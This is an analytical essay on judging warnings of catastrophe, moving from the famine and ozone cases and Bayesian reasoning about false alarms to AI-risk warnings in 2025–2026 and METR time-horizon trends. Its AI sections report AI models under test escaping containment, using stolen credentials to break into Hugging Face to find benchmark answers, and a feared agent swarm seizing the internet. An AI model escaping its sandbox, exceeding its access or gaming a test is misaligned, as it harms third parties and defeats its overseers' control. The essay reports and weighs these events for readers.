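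The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of dates. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on environmental trends such as global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people were living. *Truth Serum* shows that he would have clearly won on several measures he had suggested, including food per person. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Temperature also rose, so each side would have won on the measures it preferred.

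### From a laboratory prediction to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were excellent gases for refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where they end up. CFCs drift into the stratosphere over many years, and there ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

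Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for a long time. About half of any CFC-12 released today will still be there in 70 years. If a government waited for serious damage before banning CFCs, people would have to live with the damage for generations.

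Nobody had measured any loss of ozone when Molina and Rowland published their paper. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. The danger then seemed to recede. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by a third or more since the early 1970s. An American satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted such a loss. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but they had considered only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold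 air, and thin clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone within weeks when sunlight returns in spring.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that linked the ozone hole to chlorine. At first the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But it also committed governments to review the science regularly, and by 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. The negotiators therefore needed only enough evidence in 1987 to justify the first limits, because governments could tighten them as more evidence arrived.

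The climate models in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* suggest that a modern monitoring network would have detected human damage to the ozone layer by 1957, more than 15 years before Molina and Rowland's paper. The damage would have shown up first in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Ozone fell faster elsewhere, but in that region it naturally varies so little that even a slight decline would have stood out.

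### The world avoided

To find out what the treaty achieved, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year. In their model, chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another, so a loss of ozone can change the circulation that carries ozone around the planet. These were the main results:

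| Year | In the simulated world |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of the world's ozone has gone, compared with 1980 |
| 2053–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
| 2060 | Skin-burning radiation has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer |
| 2065 | 67% of the world's ozone has gone |

By then the holes over both poles last all year, and five minutes of summer sun in a city such as Washington is enough to cause a sunburn.

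The tropical collapse shows that a steady trend can be poor evidence of safety. In the simulation, ozone in that layer stays constant until about 2053 and then disappears within five years, because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone monitoring only that layer would have seen nothing wrong for decades, and because CFCs last so long, a ban in 2053 would have come much too late.

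The chemistry behind this account is solid, and researchers can check the same kind of model by running it with real emissions and comparing the result with satellite measurements. The review *It's official* notes that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would affect sea temperatures, and what more ultraviolet light would do to the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

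The assumption that people would never have acted is harder to accept. Growth of 3% a year is modest, but it would have multiplied production by ten between 1987 and 2065, and surely some government would have acted before two-thirds of the ozone was gone. The simulation therefore estimates the harm from never acting, while the treaty's benefit is only the difference in harm between acting in 1987 and acting later. That difference could still be very large, because at 3% growth a delay of 23 years would have doubled annual production and more than doubled the total amount of CFCs ever made.

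### Two ozone holes in opposite directions

Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, WMO reports. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

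Repairing the Antarctic ozone layer takes about 80 years from the signing of the Montreal Protocol, even though most people consider it the most successful treaty of its kind.

The amount of chlorine is a better guide to whether the danger is growing than the size of the latest two ozone holes, which also depended on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and cites an estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. The weather changed between those two years, but the amount of chlorine hardly did.

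The recovery isn't guaranteed. Countries have phased out 99.5% of the controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments believed that only 0.5% would leak and that the use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073. (That implies a starting point of 2066, much later than WMO's 2040, probably because the study tracks the chemicals rather than the ozone.)

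### Telling a heeded warning from a false alarm

Here is what the public eventually sees after a warning:

| | People act in time | People don't act |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| The danger wasn't real | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Three of the four outcomes look the same, so judging a warning requires other evidence: a mechanism that has passed tests, a measured precursor, and a credible account of what would have happened otherwise.

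The ozone warning does well on these tests. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. Measurements from aircraft that flew into the hole in 1987 showed that ozone dropped sharply just where the chlorine compound ClO rose. The thinning over Halley Bay was a precursor in the strict sense, an early and local case of the harm itself. The world-avoided model provides the missing comparison with a world that had not regulated CFCs, with the reservations above. In 1974, however, only the laboratory test was possible, and the hole later showed that it was incomplete.

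The famine books correctly predicted population growth, but their conclusion also required crop yields to lag behind, and yields had been rising for decades in the United States, Japan and Mexico.

For several years, the world's shrinking food safety margin seemed to prove the Paddocks right. One measure of that margin adds the grain reserves of exporting countries to the potential harvest from idle American cropland. It fell from 105 days of world consumption in 1961 to 55 days in 1973 and 31 days in 1976. At that average pace, it would have reached zero in about 1982. The decline was real, but part of it happened because farmers had resumed sowing the idle land, as intended. Higher prices also encouraged farmers everywhere to grow more, and a record harvest in 1976 allowed stocks to recover a little. A shrinking margin is a weaker sign of famine than a rising number of hungry people would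 have been.

The danger of famine was probably real, and people did act on it. Fear of hunger was one reason the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for crop research in Mexico in the 1940s, and without the new varieties the 1970s might have been much worse. One could therefore argue that the famine warnings worked, but people had acted before either book came out, and the new seed was already planted in India in 1967.

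Ehrlich also cannot claim that people prevented the rise in deaths he predicted, because he had written that nothing could prevent it. Molina and Rowland warned about what would happen if emissions continued, so the treaty that cut emissions did not refute their warning. In general, claiming that the window has already closed is riskier than claiming that it is closing, because any good outcome, whether from luck or hard work, refutes the first claim.

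Forty years later, Paul Ehrlich and Anne Ehrlich, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that it was still a useful lens "despite its flaws" (the Environment & Society Portal reproduces the passage). They also credited it with starting a worldwide debate. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the book's predictions were right.

### How much a failed prophecy should count

Suppose that experts examine 1,000 possible threats, of which 5% are real. Someone issues a warning about 90% of the real threats and 30% of the others:

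| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| No warning | 5 | 665 | 670 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 threats with a warning, 45 (14%) are real, so 86% of the warnings are false alarms. A warning still nearly triples the probability that the threat is real. Where nobody has warned, the probability is only 0.7%. A warning can therefore be a reason for concern even if most such warnings turn out to be wrong.

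The discount depends on how freely people warn about threats that aren't real:

| Share of unreal threats that get a warning | Chance that a threat with a warning is real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% |

Raising the estimated share from 20% to 30% lowers the probability from 19% to 14%, a noticeable but modest reduction. In the last row, people warn about everything, so their warnings contain no information and the probability returns to its starting value of 5%. A long record of false alarms is therefore no reason to think a threat is less likely than if nobody had mentioned it.

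Evidence about a particular threat can outweigh the whole record of earlier warnings. Suppose researchers look for a measurable precursor to each threat that people have warned about, and find one for 80% of the real threats and 10% of the unreal ones. If they find one, the chance that the threat is real rises from 14% to 56%. If they find none, it falls to 3%. The probability that the ozone threat was real jumped in this way in 1985. With these numbers, a few years of measurement is far more informative than arguing about how often earlier warnings were wrong.

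Whether 14% is enough to act on depends on how much would be lost by acting, as with the asteroid. People could give up CFC sprays with little loss and return to them if the warning proved wrong, but cutting off food aid to India would have done serious harm that could not be undone.

### Which warnings to count

All of this assumes that somebody can count warnings fairly, which is doubtful. Nobody has a list of threats that were not real and that nobody warned about, so nobody could measure the 30% in the example. People have only collections of famous warnings, usually put together by someone who wants to make a point. Ehrlich appears in nearly every collection because his prediction was extreme, his book sold millions of copies and he named the decade in which it would happen. More careful forecasts of food shortages from the same years are harder to remember and score.

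Warnings that lead people to prevent a disaster also tend to drop out of the count, so warnings look less accurate when people respond to them well. If people had prevented about half of the 45 real catastrophes in the example, a judge who counted only the disasters that happened would find 22 or 23 among 330 warnings and conclude that 7% were justified, when the true figure is about 14%.

The verdict also depends on how strictly the warnings are scored, and a judge who is strict with one side and lenient with the other can reach almost any conclusion. A strict judge could mark the 1974 ozone warning as wrong because it did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole, while a lenient one could give the Paddocks partial credit because famines struck Bangladesh and Ethiopia in the 1970s.

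For warnings of human extinction, the problem behind the anthropic shadow also applies, since a list compiled by survivors can't include a correct one.

It is more useful to compare a new warning with past warnings that share its mechanism than with all "predictions of doom", a very broad class whose members mostly share only a tone. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and forecasts of worldwide famine based on that argument have failed repeatedly, usually because they left out what farmers and inventors would do. A new forecast with the same omission deserves much less weight. Ehrlich's mistake about crop yields, however, had no bearing on what chlorine does to ozone, so his failure, already plain in 1985, gave sceptics no good reason to doubt the scientists who had just found the ozone hole.

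## Expert warnings in 2025 and 2026 that time to control AI is running out

Unlike the famine and ozone warnings, the current warnings about AI can be judged only by their content and evidence, because their outcomes aren't known yet. The most systematic is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI is likely to do by 2030, and concludes that the window for avoiding catastrophe "remains open but is narrowing".

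### What the 272 experts estimated

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only the ones they knew about, so each rating comes from 34 to 163 people.

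For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilisation. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These are some of the average chances of catastrophe within five years:

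| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, design weapons or copy itself) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The financial threshold is fairly low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would say it set back civilisation. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

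The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined chance. The average number of risks expected to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on the correlation, though. Adding the chances for those 18 risks to the chances for the other six, which are each at least 5%, gives at least 2.1. So if the experts are right, more than two of the 24 risks should on average cause a catastrophe by September 2030. (A single event could count twice, since a bioweapon designed with AI involves both weapons and dangerous capabilities.) If none has done so by then, that will be evidence against the estimates, but its strength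 will depend on the correlation.

Participants in forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures for AI, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was much higher, at about 800 million deaths. Severe epidemics become about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in intensity. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, raising the threshold 800-fold would make them about 100 times rarer and reduce 21.5% to 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow this pattern, so the threshold may explain most of the gap or only part of it.

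Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The team recruited them through a database, referrals from colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two channels, through which it invited 826 people and 163 took part. If those 163 had given an average of 21.5% and the other 663 would have said 5%, the average for all 826 would be about 8%.

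### Why one survey can't show that the window is narrowing

The survey does support the first half of the conclusion. The experts think pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half, so in their view useful action is still possible.

The survey did not measure change over time, so it cannot show that the window is narrowing. Its three rounds took place within about two months, and experts revised their answers after reading other people's, so differences between rounds show how the group's opinion settled rather than a trend in the window itself. Nobody asked the experts how much less the same efforts would achieve if they began in 2028, or which measures would work at all. The "narrowing" is the authors' own judgement. It may well be right, but the data are equally compatible with a widening window.

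Saeri and colleagues propose tracking expert opinion over time, which would help if the surveys asked the right questions. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. If a survey in September 2027 again asked about the period up to 2030, the answer should fall to 13.5% even if the yearly danger hadn't changed, because only three years would remain. Asking about the next five years each time would avoid this. A rising figure would then show that the hazard was growing, while a narrowing window would show up as a shrinking difference between the two scenarios, which is now 9.5 percentage points for dangerous capabilities. The experts would also need to have the same measures in mind each time, but this survey barely defined "pragmatic efforts".

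### The deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a deadline, now less than four weeks away, for an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Possible red lines include bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

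Governments have no such international prohibition with enforcement, though some regulate AI in other ways. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July, and the second is due in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). Two members of Congress proposed a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The European Union bans some uses of AI within its borders.

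The organisers' plan was more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 a UN resolution would invite negotiations on a treaty, or willing governments would launch them in a joint statement, with the treaty itself to be written later.

A missed campaign deadline doesn't show that the window has closed, because the date was never a point of no return. The organisers chose 2026 because they thought there might be less room to act later, "both technically and politically", and because of a forecast that AI would probably be able to copy itself and spread across the internet by 2027. The Pandemic Agreement was adopted three years and five months after the decision to negotiate it. If mid-2027 is the point of no return for a ban on AI that can spread this way, a treaty that took as long would have had to start in early 2024, so the window for such a treaty closed well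 before the campaign began. A joint statement that takes six months could start as late as the end of 2026, but it would not provide for inspections.

The missed deadline is some evidence about lead time. Governments are moving more slowly than the organisers hoped, and a longer lead time shortens the window even if AI develops exactly as expected. If the campaign simply changes 2026 to 2027, it will invite the same complaint as the climate slogans about how many years are left.

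### The Collingridge dilemma

The claim that control will get "increasingly difficult" concerns people's ability to change a technology, and it is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the classic argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a ban on CFCs would have cost almost nothing around 1930, when they were new, but nobody had a reason to want one. By 1974, when scientists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world.

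People often use the Collingridge dilemma as an argument for acting early, but it has two sides. In this invented example, a measure succeeds only if people know what to do and can still do it:

| When people act | They know what to do | They can still do it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| In between | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Late | 80% | 20% | 16% |

Control keeps getting harder over the whole period, but the best time to act is in the middle of it. To show that this time has come, one has to argue that knowledge has improved enough and that waiting to learn more would do too much harm.

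In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He regards current models as a "gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down became more valuable between 2023 and 2026, while the time left was shrinking. Supporters of the 2023 pause could answer that it would have been easier to agree on because far less money was at stake then.

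Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse. In the summer of 2026, governments still had a good deal of leverage to reverse or delay releases of the leading American models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials raised concerns, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The dilemma is more serious for openly released models, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have been able to download. It will also get worse for models that companies run themselves, as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on them.

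### The July letter and the break-in behind it

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The developer Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter.

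The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, such as a way to check that rival companies and countries are really slowing down, but they did not ask for a pause. The letter is mainly about lead time. If a slowdown takes years to prepare, preparations have to begin before anyone knows whether it will be necessary, just as engineers might have had to start building a spacecraft while an asteroid's path was still uncertain. One can accept this without thinking that a catastrophe is likely. Amodei had made a related point in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

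The letter followed a serious incident. OpenAI was testing two models on a cybersecurity benchmark in a closed environment. Nolan reports that they escaped to the internet through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told the police, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

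As with nuclear near misses, it matters how far the incident got. The test environment failed to contain the models, and OpenAI was slow to realise what the models had done. But one company's defences worked even though it wasn't expecting the models, and nobody was hurt. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI has promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

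### What researchers said in September

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post, Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

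Two better-known researchers followed with similar warnings. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

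These statements differ in how much information they contain about time. Hinton's 10% is an estimate of the size of the danger. It has no date, so it is compatible with a window of two years or fifty. Christiano's "very near term" is a claim about time, but it is too vague to check. Hubinger's admission may be the most useful of the three, because a senior employee is in a position to know whether it is true. If the protective measure doesn't exist yet, its lead time includes the time to invent it.

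### Six to twelve months

Amodei's September essay contains the most specific warning. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. His second reason for concern was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them. He worries that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm that behaved equally badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

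The Associated Press's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) dates the warning to Saturday 12 September, so the period runs from March to September 2027. Amodei could still be right if no attack has happened by then, because he said that such a swarm could be capable of the attack, and a capability can exist without anyone seeing it used. Companies may also take more care because of the warning.

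The two parts of the forecast can still be tested separately. Researchers could measure how many defended computers a swarm can seize and hold on a closed network, and how often agents attack things outside their task. If the abilities grow as predicted but the bad behaviour becomes rare, the warning will have been wrong in an important way, since it assumed that misalignment would stay about the same. One incident isn't enough to tell whether misalignment will persist at that level, though Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

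### How much time the November proposals would buy

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and measures to control the pace of development, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead.

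Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the waiting period would delay advances in AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Anthropic's voluntary trial of a 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it.

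Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The five-month wait is less than half of the shorter figure, but he would let an agency lengthen it and the other measures might add to the delay, so it doesn't contradict his hope. To be in force before the period he warned about, the law would have to go from an outline to enforcement in three to nine months.

Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. That would require a deal with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to start negotiating one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This disagreement affects the length of the window, because the lead time may be a year or two if careful engineering is enough, but nobody knows the lead time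 if aligning much stronger systems needs a scientific breakthrough.

### Regulatory capture and other motives

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the November plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that large companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that in September Sacks had already called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

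The charge of regulatory capture is reasonable. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also supports export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. Warnings of enormous danger can also be good advertising, since they imply that the product is very powerful.

There are good replies, though. A waiting period for models "with significantly greater capabilities" restricts the leading companies more than those behind them. The FRONTIER Act would put most of its requirements on the largest developers. The evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty, because Hugging Face found the intruders first. Others had also raised the alarm before Coxon did in September. The July letter came six weeks earlier, and on 4 September the lawmakers behind the three state laws had asked AI companies to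 agree on a common pace, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

Motives affect how much a warning should count when the listener can't check the evidence. Suppose the chance of serious danger is 10% to begin with. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, the warning raises the chance only to 14%. Now suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is serious and a 2% chance if it isn't. That resignation raises the chance to 36%, because the researcher is much less likely to give up a job when the danger isn't serious.

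But the public hears about whichever researcher resigns. Among 100 such researchers who decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 87% even when there is no serious danger. A single resignation is therefore almost no evidence of serious danger, though ten would be strong evidence. The July letter has a similar weakness, because it lists more than a thousand people who agreed but gives no count of their colleagues who read it and declined.

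### Researchers who expect more time

Some researchers doubt the catastrophic scenarios themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. Society would then have time to notice and correct failures. They also warned that restricting AI to a few companies could create new dangers by concentrating power, and preferred to strengthen defences against misuse and accidents.

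If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, leverage will fall slowly too, and the window for most measures is much longer than the warnings suggest. The usual reply is that loss of control could begin inside an AI company, before anyone else has adopted the system. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection against it. But ordinary security at Hugging Face stopped the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such defences will keep up, and another year or two of incidents should provide evidence on that.

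### New evidence and new speakers

Warnings about AI became much more frequent in 2026, but only some of them contained new evidence about the danger:

| 2026 | Event | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei warns of civilisation-level damage | A long statement of a familiar concern |
| June | Anthropic reports that its models write most of its code | Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research |
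| Summer | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Evidence of harmful behaviour outside a test environment |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Rival companies' staff speak together |
| 8–10 September | Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano and Hinton | An admission by Hubinger and a change of mind by Christiano |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | A change of position, based on the events of the summer |
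| 30 November | Amodei outlines a law | Proposals |

The January entry comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Most of the later warnings respond to the same two developments, the faster progress and the break-in. Treating the letter, the four researchers and the two essays as seven separate reasons for concern therefore counts the same evidence several times.

An expert's warning is more informative when it reflects a change of mind than when it repeats an earlier view. Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, so his alarm is more surprising than that of Hinton, who had been warning for years. Amodei's shift is also informative. He rejected a pause in 2023 and has since urged a slowdown, although he still opposes a pause.

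The people giving the warnings have also changed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, including religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Nine months later, people who were building the systems were asking for help. Insiders may have seen something worrying, but speaking out may also have become safer. The thousandth employee to sign such a letter takes very little risk compared with the first executive, who could lose the support of investors and colleagues.

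More warnings have not made Washington more willing to act. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that by October lawmakers were calling the heads of AI companies a "monumental political liability". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later all asked for strict limits on the same day. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside his own company. In Kingdon's terms, many people now recognise the problem and several have proposed solutions, but the political mood is unfavourable, so the policy window may be shut just when the companies most want to use it.

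## What measured trends say about the time left with AI

Warnings show what people believe about AI, and many are prompted by the same few events. Measurements repeated in the same way are better evidence of change. The best known for AI is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and the best models of late 2026 have a horizon of about a working week. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention a comparison between time horizons and the long record of carbon dioxide in the air, which made a slow danger visible.

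### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR has a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. It pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Then it runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

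log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human needs for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, is shorter. If β is 0.6, it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of one working week has an 80% horizon of one working day.

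The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the human times are for someone new to a project. An employee who knows the code would often be quicker. "Half the time" is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

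### The latest values

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Best models, November 2026 | about a working week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, but 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the November update gives 3.6 months. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year.

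Individual time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5. Over those six months, horizons doubled every five months if the true figure was 5.3 hours, and every five weeks if it was 66. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but the November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also states in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

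### What the curve leaves out

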